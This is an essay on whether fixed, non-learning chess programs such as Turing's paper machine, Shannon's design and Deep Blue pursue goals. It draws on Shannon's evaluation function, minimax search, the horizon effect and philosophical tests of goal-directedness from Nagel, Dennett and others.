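# Chess engines and other fixed game-playing programs as cases of goal pursuit without learning

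## What the question is, and the terms it needs

A chess engine is a computer program that receives a chess position and returns a move. Stockfish, a free engine that a community of developers maintains in public, is one of the strongest. Anyone can download a copy and play a thousand games against it, and the program will be the same afterwards because it does not learn from its wins or losses. Yet most of those games will have reached a position that nobody had seen before, and the engine will have gone on to win from there against replies that no programmer had foreseen. It is natural to say that the engine was trying to win. Whether this can be literally true of something that does not learn and cannot alter itself is disputed. Chess is a good place to study the question because the goal of the game is well defined and the program's workings are open to inspection.

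Engines improve from one release to the next, through changes their developers make to the program. According to the Stockfish project's announcement, version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them, and a lead of 44 points corresponds to an expected score of about 56 per cent. An existing copy of version 18 still plays as it did when it was released.

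### The terms

A program consists of instructions and the stored numbers they use, called parameters. In a chess engine, when the king is in check, an instruction might remove the moves that don't end the check. A parameter might be the 5 in "a rook is worth five pawns". A *fixed program* is one whose instructions and parameters do not change while it is in use. A downloaded copy of Stockfish is fixed, though other data inside it changes during a game.

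A chess engine chooses its moves mostly by *runtime search*, which means that it generates possible future positions and compares them when it has to move. Suppose White can take a bishop with a rook. The engine makes the capture on an internal board, finds that Black's queen can take the rook, and lowers its score for the capture. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it also needs an *evaluation function*, a rule that scores how good a position is without looking further ahead. The simplest such rule adds up the pieces on each side. Engines combine search and evaluation through some form of minimax, which picks the move that leads to the best outcome if the opponent replies as well as possible. Stockfish's developers advise users who want the strongest move to let the engine analyse for long enough. The same program may well find a better move in a minute than in a second,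 without having learned anything in between.

A *policy* maps each position to a move, or to probabilities over moves. A memorised opening repertoire is a partial policy. Viewed from outside, a searching engine has a policy too, because each position yields one move if the engine has a fixed thinking time, no randomness and an empty memory at the start. The important difference is whether a program stores the mapping or works out each move by search when a position arrives.

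*Working state* is what a program stores during a computation and can discard without becoming a different program. The standard chess example is the hash table, where an engine stores the positions it has examined and their scores so that it doesn't repeat the work. *Learning* is a change in how a system responds that is caused by its experience and kept for later occasions. Some engines have also learned in this sense. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Persistent Hash Table* describes a table that keeps important positions from earlier games so that the engine doesn't repeat opening lines that went badly.

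The line between a fixed program and one that learns is less clear than the definitions suggest. According to the forum thread *How often do engines clear their hash memory*, Stockfish keeps its hash table between moves, and clearing it depends on a "new game" signal, so one game in an automated match might leave traces in the next. This is weak evidence that Stockfish learns, since the engine still plays to win when the table is cleared before every game.

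*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own instructions or parameters. It often accompanies learning, but either can occur without the other. An engine that replaced its piece values with random ones every night would modify itself without learning anything. An engine with a persistent table learns without changing its instructions, though whether the table counts as one of its parameters is a matter of convention.

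### Three claims about learning and goals

An objector who says that a chess engine "only follows its program", and so has no goals, may have any of three things in mind:

1. The *current-learning claim*: a system has goals only while it can still learn.
2. The *learning-history claim*: a system has goals only if learning shaped its behaviour at some time.
3. The *self-modification claim*: a system has goals only if it can change its own program.

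Each of the three claims is universal, so one counterexample would refute it. An engine that people wrote entirely by hand, including its piece values, and that stays fixed in use cannot learn, has never learned, and cannot change itself. If such an engine has the goal of winning, all three claims are false.

A *frozen network* is weaker evidence. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, were set by training and no longer change. If a frozen network pursues a win, that refutes the current-learning claim and the self-modification claim. It does not refute the learning-history claim, because learning once shaped the network. Present-day Stockfish is hard to use against the learning-history claim because part of it is trained. Its developers removed the hand-written evaluation function in version 16, which the Chessprogramming wiki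 dates to 30 June 2023, and the engine has since relied on neural networks to score positions. Anyone who cites Stockfish against the claim has to show that its goal owes nothing to the trained part. Older and simpler programs are clearer evidence against the claim.

The learning-history claim can't be rescued by pointing out that the programmers learned chess, because that learning took place in the programmers. If a maker's education were enough, every manufactured object would have the required history, and the claim would no longer distinguish one thing from another. More careful versions of the claim appear in a debate to which Fred Dretske, Tim Räz and Patrick Butlin have contributed, Butlin with "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2022).

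Not all biologists have thought that goals require learning. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there. Mayr distinguished closed programs, whose instructions are hard-wired, from open ones, which acquired information can modify. He thought that most complex animal behaviour comes from open programs, but he did not make openness a condition of having a goal.

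### Three tests of goal pursuit

A defender of any of the three claims can easily reply that the hand-written engine has no goal and so is not a counterexample. It would beg the question to answer that the engine obviously has a goal, or to insist that it has none because it cannot learn. Resolving this requires a test of goal pursuit that does not mention learning, and there are three reasonable candidates.

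The oldest account of goal-directedness comes from twentieth-century philosophers of science, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, who were looking for a property that animals, organs and guided missiles might share. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) sets out their answer as two conditions. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if, within a certain range, it compensates for disturbances and so stays on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. In chess, the opponent supplies a disturbance each turn and tries to make it as difficult as possible to overcome. An engine that gives checkmate from thousands of different middlegames, and changes its plan when the defender finds a good move,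 is plastic and persistent with respect to checkmate.

Tugby stresses that on this theory goal-directedness is a "here-and-now" property that depends on how the system is currently organised. Even a system that came about by accident could have it. Accepting the test therefore means giving up the learning-history claim, so a defender of that claim will want to reject the test.

There are independent reasons to resist this test for goal-directedness. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl passes it, because the marble ends at the bottom wherever on the side it is released and rolls back when nudged. Nagel knew of such cases and added the condition that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau works through five readings of this condition and finds that each either admits the marble or some elaborate pendulum, or excludes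 a genuine case such as the regulation of water in the blood. On the most promising reading, the balance between disturbance and correction has to come from the way the system is built, and not merely from laws of nature. A chess engine meets this condition, because its program, rather than a law of physics, connects the arrival of a knight on f5 with the retreat of a king from g7. But the marble meets it too, since its return depends on the bowl being intact.

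The test can also be too strict. An engine that loses every game to a stronger one never checkmates its opponent, but it seems to play for a win as much as its opponent does. The obvious repair is a counterfactual test, which a system passes if it *would* reach the outcome in suitable circumstances. Tugby argues that the straightforward versions either face counterexamples or become empty. The problem is smaller for chess engines than for most systems, because we can create suitable circumstances by giving the engine a weaker opponent.

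Daniel Dennett's test for goal pursuit used a chess computer from the start. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent could try to predict the machine's moves. He can take the *design stance*, assuming that nothing breaks and working out the move from the program's instructions. He can take the *physical stance* and trace the electrical effects through the hardware, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Or he can take the *intentional stance*, ascribing to the machine a goal and some information about the board, and predicting that it will make the move that best serves the goal given that information. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so only the intentional stance still worked. On this test, a system pursues a goal if we can predict its behaviour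 better from its goal than from its mechanism.

Dennett says the intentional stance works whatever a machine is made of and however it came about, so learning again has no special place. The definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine should help to explain and predict it, whether or not it "really" has them. Dennett calls the rationality of a thing that can only play chess "pinched and artificial".

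This is harder to apply to a strong engine, because a weaker player cannot predict its exact moves. Anyone who could always predict Stockfish's reply would play as well as Stockfish. Dennett acknowledges this and counts the predictor's own weakness among the reasons such predictions are precarious. But knowing the engine's goal still helps predict the result, so a beginner can be confident that he will lose even when he has no idea which move is coming.

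*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* says that the intentional stance has to be *required* for reliable prediction. This answers the familiar objection that the stance applies too easily, since one can also "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to. Physics predicts the lectern at least as well. But an observer who could predict everything from physics would never need to appeal to goals, which raises the question of whether goals depend on who is looking. Dennett's later position, quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, is that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" which one can nevertheless discern only by adopting the predictive strategy. For engines, such an observer can actually exist, because a second computer with the same program and settings can, barring randomness, predict every move. But it does so by carrying out the same search for the best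 move, so it is hard to see it as a rival to explanation by goals.

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, sets a stricter standard. A thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. That one mechanism accounts for everything the thermostat does, so Bennett concludes that the explanation in terms of a goal is false and should be dropped. His standard does not clearly settle whether the same is true of a chess engine. The engine could also be said to have a single mechanism, "search, evaluate, take the best", but nobody can tell which move that rule will produce without running it, whereas the thermostat's rule shows its whole behaviour at a glance.

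Both tests use only what can be observed from outside, as Nagel intended. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agreed with him that we attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine an internal program that controls it. We can examine a chess engine's program, however. Okasha adds that the argument for external tests was never compelling, because it confuses how we tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it goal-directed.

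The remaining test concerns how a system works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Learning algorithms meet the definition because they search through possible parameters, as do planning algorithms, which search through possible plans. A hand-written engine that searches at runtime is a planner, and therefore an optimizer, even if no part of it ever learned. However, what it explicitly maximises is usually the score from its evaluation function, which is based on material, king safety and similar features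 and is a stand-in for winning, sometimes a poor one.

The definition does not immediately settle the question for frozen networks. Hubinger and colleagues observe that once training ends, a network's output depends on what is inside the network and no longer on the objective used to train it. The network may or may not contain a search. They also grant that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that interest them.

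Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two tic-tac-toe programs for which the tests for goal pursuit give different results. One reads the rules and applies minimax, and the other looks up each move in a complete table. They play identically, so no record of their ordinary games could distinguish them, though only the first one searches. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table produces the same moves as before and loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that a goal should let us predict behaviour in new circumstances. He does not define goal pursuit by search, however, because many humans pursue goals with no explicit goal stored in the brain, and a program that searched its options for one beginning with the letter A would hardly be pursuing a goal.

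Some philosophers would say that none of these tests is sufficient for a genuine goal. Bedau argues that the plasticity-and-persistence approach fails because it tries to do without values. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain success and error by how an agent's own patterns of sensing and moving depend on one another, and a chess program has no such patterns.

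## Turing's and Shannon's chess programs, worked by hand

The oldest chess programs, which people wrote entirely by hand, are the clearest candidates for a counterexample to all three claims. Around 1950, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had described the universal computer in 1936, each designed one on paper. Turing carried out his rules himself with a pencil. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) outlined the subprograms that a computer would need, but Shannon had not yet run them.

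Shannon mentions a machine player that predates both designs, a device that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 for a single ending, king and rook against king. It played the side with the rook and forced checkmate in a few moves however its human opponent defended. The device passes the plasticity-and-persistence test with respect to checkmate, and it learned nothing. But it did not need to compare possible futures, because an explicit set of rules covers that ending, whereas no such set is known for a whole game of chess.

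### Shannon's formula

Chess involves no chance and both players see everything, so if both sides play perfectly, every position is a win for White, a draw, or a win for Black. If some simple function returned +1, 0 or −1 for these three cases, a machine playing White could play perfectly by trying each legal move and taking the one with the highest value. Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, has such a function, and Westinghouse exhibited a machine that used it.

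Nobody knows such a function for chess. One could instead follow every line of play to its end and work backwards, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines from the starting position. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary that gave the right move for every position would need roughly 10^43 entries. Shannon therefore proposed an approximate evaluation function:

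f(P) = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + …

On the left, P is the position. On the right, each Δ is White's number minus Black's, and K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are harder to defend than other pawns. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. A positive total favours White.

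Suppose that White is a pawn down, but one of Black's pawns is doubled and another isolated, and White has 35 legal moves to Black's 28. The missing pawn contributes −1, Black's two weak pawns contribute +1, and White's seven extra moves contribute +0.7. The total is +0.7, a slight advantage for White under the formula.

The king's weight of 200 accounts for checkmate. Any number larger than all the other terms together would do, because then no amount of material could compensate for losing the king. Shannon took the piece values from maxims of good play, which he regarded as generalisations from many games with "only a kind of statistical validity". The weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were his own rough estimates. Players learned from experience that a rook is worth about five pawns, so here again people did the learning, not the program.

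### A small tree

Choosing moves by the formula alone leads to bad play, as a small example shows. White is to move, material is level, and neither king is exposed. For simplicity, the score counts only material and a 3-point penalty for an exposed king. In move A, White's queen captures a pawn that another black pawn protects. Move B captures nothing. Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Score at once | First reply | Second reply | Worst outcome |
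|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −8 (Black takes the queen) | +1 (Black overlooks it) | −8 |
| B | 0 | 0 (Black defends well) | +3 (Black exposes his king) | 0 |

A program that looks one ply ahead scores the position immediately after each of its own moves. It finds +1 for A and 0 for B, so it takes the pawn. A program that looks two plies ahead scores the four positions after Black's replies instead. Black wants the score to be low, so the program assumes that A will lead to −8 and B to 0, and it chooses B. This is minimax. In Shannon's notation White's moves are M_i and Black's possible answers are M_ij, and White chooses the M_i for which

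min over j of f(M_ij M_i P)

is greatest. For a deeper search one alternates further: the program takes the maximum wherever White is to move and the minimum wherever Black is, working back from the last positions to the present one.

Both programs use the same evaluation function, and neither has learned that protected pawns are dangerous to capture. The program that searches deeper avoids the capture because it generated the position in which the queen is gone. Search helps here because the evaluation function is wrong about the position right after the capture. An exact function would have given that position its true value, and a one-ply search would have been enough. The procedure also doesn't depend on what the scores stand for, so if we reversed the sign of each, it would play just as methodically to lose material.

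The program can reach the same decision with less work. Suppose it examines B first and finds that B is worth 0. It then turns to A and finds the reply that takes the queen, worth −8. Since Black can choose that reply, A is worth −8 at most. The program already has a move worth 0, so it can reject A without looking at the remaining reply. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*, after two numbers that the search keeps track of, the best result each side can already guarantee. Pruning skips only lines that could not affect the result, so the program still finds the same value for the position as minimax.

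How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. If the program had started with A, it would have had to score all four final positions, because −8 is too low to rule out anything under B. With b legal moves in every position and a search of d plies, plain minimax scores b^d final positions. If the best move always comes first, alpha-beta scores only b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. That is 3 positions instead of 4 for the small tree, and 53,999 instead of 729 million for 30 legal moves and six plies.

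The program keeps the 0 from its examination of B, and this changes what it does with A. The 0 is working state rather than learning, since it is of no use once the program has moved. Shannon estimated that a six-ply search would need about 3,000 bits of working state to hold a few positions, some lists of moves and the best values found so far.

### Two search strategies

Shannon called a search that follows every line to the same depth a *type A* strategy, and he thought it would be slow and weak. Searching six plies would require about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move even at one microsecond each. The search also stops at its fixed depth even in the middle of an exchange of queens, when the count of material is meaningless.

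Shannon's *type B* strategy adds two functions. The first, g(P), is 1 if the position P is unsettled, meaning that a piece is attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defend it, or that a check is possible on a square the opponent controls. Otherwise it is 0. The program follows a line until g(P) is 0, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten. In the example above, a pawn attacks a queen in the position after A, so g is 1 and the program would not stop to count material there. The second function, h(P, M), rates how much a move M is worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks get high values, and the required value rises as the search deepens, so the program considers every first move but only the more forceful replies later.

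Type B was nearer to how people play. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master examined 16 variations and 44 positions in all before choosing his move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, early programmers also preferred type B, although their programs could miss tactics that the selection rules excluded. This preference lasted until the 1970s, when type A programs overtook type B programs. The wiki's *Type A Strategy* credits the change to alpha-beta and its refinements. Better algorithms and faster machines thus made chess programs much stronger without the programs having to learn from their games.

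Shannon compared his improved program to a beginner who knows some principles of the game and has enormous energy and accuracy in calculation, but no experience. He still expected it to play a fairly strong game. It would also readily give up its queen to force checkmate, provided the whole combination fell within the depth of its search. An observer would naturally say that the program gave up the queen in order to win. The program has no stored rule for that sacrifice, which lowers its material count by nine. It chooses the move because its search finds checkmate at the end of the line.

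### Turing's paper machine

Turing worked out his rules with the economist David Champernowne, and the program became known as Turochamp. According to ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, the stated aim was for a machine given an ordinary position to calculate for two or three minutes and then indicate a "passably good legal move". No existing computer could run the instructions, so Turing worked through them by hand, taking more than half an hour per move.

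ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* gives some of the scoring rules. A pawn earned 0.2 points for each rank it had advanced and 0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defended it. A threat of mate was worth 1 point and a check 0.5. According to course notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, the program looked further only along lines that involved captures, which makes it a selective, or type B, program in Shannon's sense.

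Turing used his program to play two games. It beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner, and lost to Alick Glennie, a computer scientist and colleague. Only the game against Glennie survives. Turing reported the experiment in *Digital computers applied to games* (1953), his contribution to B. V. Bowden's book *Faster than Thought*.

Turing, who worked the program by hand, could learn and presumably wanted it to do well, but neither fact affected the moves as long as he followed the rules. A clerk who had never heard of chess would have arrived at the same moves by following them. However, a person can make mistakes in half an hour of arithmetic, and ChessBase notes that the score in Turing's typescript deviates at move 21. The game shows that someone could carry out such rules against a live opponent, but it is less reliable as evidence of what the rules required at each turn.

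A more serious difficulty is that the program played badly. The Irvine notes call its play "aimless", and two games, one of them against a beginner, are too few to show otherwise. The program is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searched among moves for those that score highly on a function Turing had written down. But it does much worse on Dennett's test, because someone who predicted its moves by assuming it wanted to win would presumably often be wrong. One reason may be that the scoring rules give half a point for any check, which rewards the useless checks that beginners tend to give.

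Turing's program has the simplest history, but its behaviour is only weak evidence of goal pursuit. This doesn't show that goal pursuit requires learning, because the program's faults come from a short search and crude scores, which a programmer can correct by writing a better program. Shannon's type B design improves both and involves no more learning than Turing's.

### Ashby's question

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, addressed the idea that a program can only give back what its author put into it. His article "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1952, according to the bibliography at ashby.info. An editor's introduction to Ashby (1956) and the chess article explains the underlying idea. Generating possible moves is easy, but selecting the right one is hard. Someone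 who writes a program to do the selecting gets more selection out than he put in. To the extent that intelligence consists in selection, a machine can therefore be more intelligent than its designer.

For a fixed chess program, the argument would be that the designer wrote only a general rule for choosing moves, such as "take the move whose worst outcome is best". The rule yields a particular move, such as leaving a pawn alone, only when someone supplies a position, and in most positions the designer never worked out what that move would be. The program can therefore choose a better move than he would have chosen himself.

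Shannon's observations about random play support the emphasis on selection. A machine can play chess of a sort with only the subprograms that list legal moves, by picking from the list at random. Shannon played a few games against such a player and usually checkmated it within four or five moves. He printed one of them to illustrate its "utter purposelessness". The random player has the same board, rules and legal moves as the program he proposed, and lacks only the evaluation function and the search. Without them, nobody would be tempted to say that it was trying to win.

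Shannon also noticed that a program's designer can calculate which move it will choose in any position, and so in a sense can play as well as the program. This seems to count against Ashby, since it would mean that the machine outplays its designer only because the designer runs out of time. Shannon thought that both sides should get equal time in the comparison, and that the machine might then well be stronger. This seems right for the question in Ashby's title, since chess players have clocks. The objection matters even less for the question about goals, because the designer can find the move only by repeating the search, as a second computer with the same program would.

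Ashby's reasoning removes only one objection, that all the choosing took place when the program was written. It does not show that the program pursues a goal, because an output the designer did not foresee need not be a goal or a means to one. A pocket calculator, for example, returns products that its designer never worked out, but it does not pursue them. The case for goal pursuit has to rest on the kind of choosing the program does, which is to compare moves by what they lead to against an opponent who resists.

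### Wiener's complaint and Samuel's checkers program

Shannon conceded that his program had a serious defect in that it "will not learn by mistakes". It would always make the same move in the same position, so an opponent who had won once could keep winning by repeating his moves. Shannon suggested that the program choose at random among moves of nearly equal value and store a few hundred standard openings. Neither measure involves learning. The random choice makes exact repetition less likely, but the program may go on overrating the bad move that the opponent exploited.

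Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, gave this defect more weight in *God and Golem, Inc.* He argued that a player who uses a fixed table of merits gives the impression of a rigid personality, whether the player is a man or a machine. He was thinking of correspondence chess, where a skilled player knows an opponent only by the moves but soon learns whether that opponent is careful or easily fooled. A trick that has worked once against a player with a fixed table will work every time.

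Wiener's remedy was to have the machine analyze its past games. It might start by weighting command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4. After a series of games, it calculates which weighting would have fitted the won games best and the lost games least, and perhaps continues with 10:3:2. Tricks that used to work against it may then fail. Wiener described the result as a machine that continually turns itself into a different machine. In the terms of the previous section, it both learns and modifies its own parameters.

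Wiener's example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which combined search with learning of this kind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, although they remained clumsy in the endgame. He later added that Samuel had not been an expert at checkers, and that after some instruction and practice Samuel could beat the program again.

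Wiener's complaint is a good reason to add learning to a game program, but not to deny that the unimproved program has a goal. The persistence condition applies only within a certain range of disturbances, and a trick that works every time falls outside it. Every system has some such limit, including Samuel's, which had trouble finishing off a beaten opponent. The limit can also be moved without learning. If the trick works because its consequences lie beyond the program's search depth, a deeper search will expose it the first time. In all positions where the opponent has no such trick, the fixed program still finds winning moves.

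Wiener's account of learning also creates a problem for anyone who thinks that goals come from learning. He says that a system learns if it adjusts how it responds to improve its performance by some criterion of merit. In checkers the criterion is winning under the rules. Wiener insists that a machine cannot learn a successful policy without an objective criterion, so the criterion must be in place before learning starts. Someone had already set winning as the goal of Samuel's program, and the program could learn to pursue it better by revising, for example, the weight it gave to mobility.

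A defender of the learning-history claim might answer that the goal was Samuel's until the program had shaped itself around it. Samuel denied that it ever became the program's. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of his reply to Wiener, published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote, and except for malfunctions nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. In his view, its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and our actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

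Samuel had lost to his own learning program, and he still saw no will in it. His argument applies to learning and fixed programs alike, because the programmer specified the rules for learning too. If it is sound, neither Turing's program nor Samuel's had goals of its own. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that learning is what gives a program goals.

The argument is doubtful. The phrase about nothing coming out confuses the rule with the choice, as Ashby's reasoning shows. Samuel also concedes a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions". In the small tree, avoiding the loss of the queen is subsidiary to maximising the score, but the program, not a programmer, derived that intention for the position when it compared the replies.

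The program's aim can also differ from what the programmer intended. Suppose that a programmer means to give the queen a weight of 9 but writes 0.9. Losing the queen for a pawn now yields +0.1, so the worst outcome of A is +0.1 and that of B is still 0. The program takes the pawn and loses its queen, and it will do the same in any similar position. The machine is working correctly, but the programmer did not intend this exchange, and it does not follow from anything he intended. To explain the move, we have to refer to the score that the program actually maximises. Samuel could reply that the programmer did specify the 0.9, if only by mistake. That would show that the programmer caused the program's aim, but not whose aim it is, a question that Räz has raised in a more careful form.

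Samuel's choice between magic and illusion leaves out a third position. Many philosophers hold that a person can have a will even if every human action has a mechanical explanation, because having a will means that one's actions depend in the right way on one's reasons. Someone who holds this view can agree with Samuel that a checkers program contains no magic, and still ask whether its moves depend in the right way on what they lead to.

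## Deep Blue: a machine that follows instructions and steers a game

Turing's program played too badly to be good evidence that a fixed program can play to win. Deep Blue, an IBM machine, played well enough to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first of the six games, Deep Blue won the second and the sixth, and the other three were draws, so the machine won by 3½ points to 2½. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. Six games are too few to settle which was stronger, but they show that the machine could win while the best human player was trying to make its positions as hard as possible.

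### The machine

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its builders, credit the result to several factors, including a chip designed to search chess positions, the use of many such chips in parallel, search extensions and a complex evaluation function. Deep Blue had 480 of these chips, attached to a computer with 30 processors. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and passed their own positions to the chips. The chips searched the last few plies and scored the results. IBM advertised a speed of 200 million positions per second. The machine came close to that in quiet positions but averaged 126 million in its longer searches during the match, enough to search nearly 23 billion positions in three minutes.

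In a three-minute search, Deep Blue examined all lines to about twelve plies and followed some much further. It gave a move credit if the move was forced, for instance because every other reply lost a piece, and it extended a line once the line had collected enough credit. In Shannon's terms, Deep Blue added a type B search to a type A search. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or an exposed king, whereas Shannon's formula lists ten.

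Deep Blue did not learn from its games. According to a Lancaster University page on the match, the development team made any changes in the way it played. C. J. Tan, the team's manager, told CNN that the program was now flexible enough for the team to change strategy between games in response to Kasparov. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, who tell the story from Kasparov's camp in *A new era*, suspected that the team had changed the evaluation function after the first game, in which case the team did the adapting. A newsgroup user called mike, who copied out Tan's remark, wondered whether Deep Blue could then be champion by itself, since it didn't learn by itself. That is a fair question about who deserved the title, but it matters less to whether Deep Blue pursued a goal, because a single game is enough to show a program playing to win.

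Deep Blue is less useful against the learning-history claim. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Gerald Tesauro, known for a program that taught itself backgammon, used his neural-network methods to help tune the evaluation function. The builders set most of the values by hand, but a defender of the claim could cite the rest as a product of learning.

The machine could also vary its moves without learning anything. After an earlier match, in 1996, Hsu told Scientific American (*The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*) that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently in the same position. The processors searched in parallel, and small differences in timing could change which results arrived first. So running an identical second machine would not have been enough to predict every move.

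### One move at three levels

The most discussed move of the match was Deep Blue's 37th in the second game. Deep Blue had White, and material was level. Its queen could go to b6, attacking a bishop and a pawn at once, and most observers expected a computer to win material whenever it could. Deep Blue instead made a quiet move, bishop to e4 (Be4). One can explain this move at three levels, which match Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.

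At the level of circuits, voltages in the chips and processors changed according to the laws of physics, with each pattern determining the next, until a screen displayed the move. A team member then moved the bishop by hand. A complete description of this kind would include every cause of the move without mentioning bishops.

At the level of the program, the explanation is a comparison of scores. Schaeffer and Plaat report that the queen move was the program's first choice until it "failed low", which means that a deeper search returned a lower score for it than the program had been working with. The program then took about 15 minutes over the move, where it normally took three. It found that Be4 kept the gain in material without the concessions that the queen move involved, and it returned Be4. (Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the long think at move 35.)

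In terms of aims, Deep Blue played Be4 because it was trying to win, and moving its queen to b6 would have given Kasparov a way back into the game. The Independent described this danger in the position one move earlier, when the queen could already go to b6. White would win two pawns, but Black would push his pawn from e5 to e4 and bring his queen to e5. A white bishop on e4 blocks that pawn. According to the move list in the Los Angeles Times (1997), White's queen reached b6 three moves after Be4, and Kasparov resigned on move 45.

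The explanations are compatible because each is useful for a different question. We need to know the circuits to work out what would have happened if a chip had overheated. We can see from the program that Deep Blue might have played the queen move if it had been short of time. Someone who knows only that White is trying to win can work out that a different black defence would have called for a different white move, which is how the grandmasters in the commentary room followed the game.

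Explaining a move by the machine's aims can also go wrong. Campbell later said that a bug had kept the program from selecting its 44th move in the first game, so it played a random move instead. That move had no purpose, and only the workings of the program explain it. Kasparov made a different mistake about Be4. He could not believe that a machine had found it, and he suggested that human players might have helped. But later engines have chosen the same move without help, including one that Corbit, in *Deep Blue*, ran to a depth of 32 plies.

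### The horizon effect

We can explain Be4 by the aim of winning because the highest-scoring move in that position helped White to win. In other positions, the highest-scoring move may not help the program win. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who was then working on chess programs at Carnegie Mellon University, described a fault that shows this in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and named it the *horizon effect*.

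The fault arises because a search has to stop somewhere. At its last ply, which Berliner called the horizon, the program scores the position and treats the score as final. Programs usually search captures beyond that point to avoid stopping halfway through an exchange, but they ignore quieter threats. Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example with a search of three plies. A black pawn on b5 attacks a white bishop on a4. The bishop's only retreat is to b3, where Black can trap it by pushing another pawn to c4, so White will lose the bishop whatever he does.

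1. The program tries the retreat. Black pushes the pawn to c4, White makes some third move, and the search stops. The check for captures then finds that Black can take the bishop, so the program gives this line a low score.
2. It tries pushing a pawn of its own to e5, where the pawn attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight. Black therefore does better to take the pawn, and White retreats the bishop to b3.
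3. That makes three plies, so the search stops again. No capture wins the bishop now, because the black pawn has not yet gone to c4. The score shows White a pawn down with the bishop safe.
4. Losing a pawn scores better than losing a bishop, so the program gives up the pawn.
5. On its next turn the search reaches two plies further and finds the push to c4, which was there all along. The program looks for another delay, and now it may give up a rook for a bishop.

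On the usual piece values, White loses six points when he could have lost only three. Giving up the pawn loses one point and exchanging the rook for a bishop loses two. Each decision looks like a smaller loss than the three points for the bishop, but the bishop still falls in the end. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

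Berliner also described a *positive* horizon effect, in which the program takes a gain too early. In one of his endgame examples, White has a pawn close to promotion. White can push it at once, forcing Black to give up a knight to stop it, or manoeuvre the bishop first, after which Black cannot prevent a new queen. A three-ply search finds only the win of the knight, so the program takes it and may then have to checkmate with just a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

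Searching deeper pushes the horizon back but does not remove it. The programmer Richard Greenblatt had his program extend its preferred line by two more plies before accepting it, which exposes the trick with the bishop but not a threat that takes two moves to carry out. Deep Blue's extensions went much further, but its search still had a horizon. In the final position of the second game, analysts found that Kasparov could have forced a draw by checking White's king for ever. Schaeffer and Plaat say that this defence lay slightly beyond Deep Blue's search. Kasparov also missed it, and he resigned. Deep Blue had allowed a draw because no position within its search showed one, whereas Berliner's program had put off a loss.

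### The win or the score

A limited search horizon raises a difficulty for the claim that Deep Blue was trying to win. Berliner wrote that for a program with such a horizon, "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function". When a bishop is doomed but is scored as safe, the program acts on the score. One might conclude that Deep Blue's only goal was a high score, and that winning was a side effect that usually followed.

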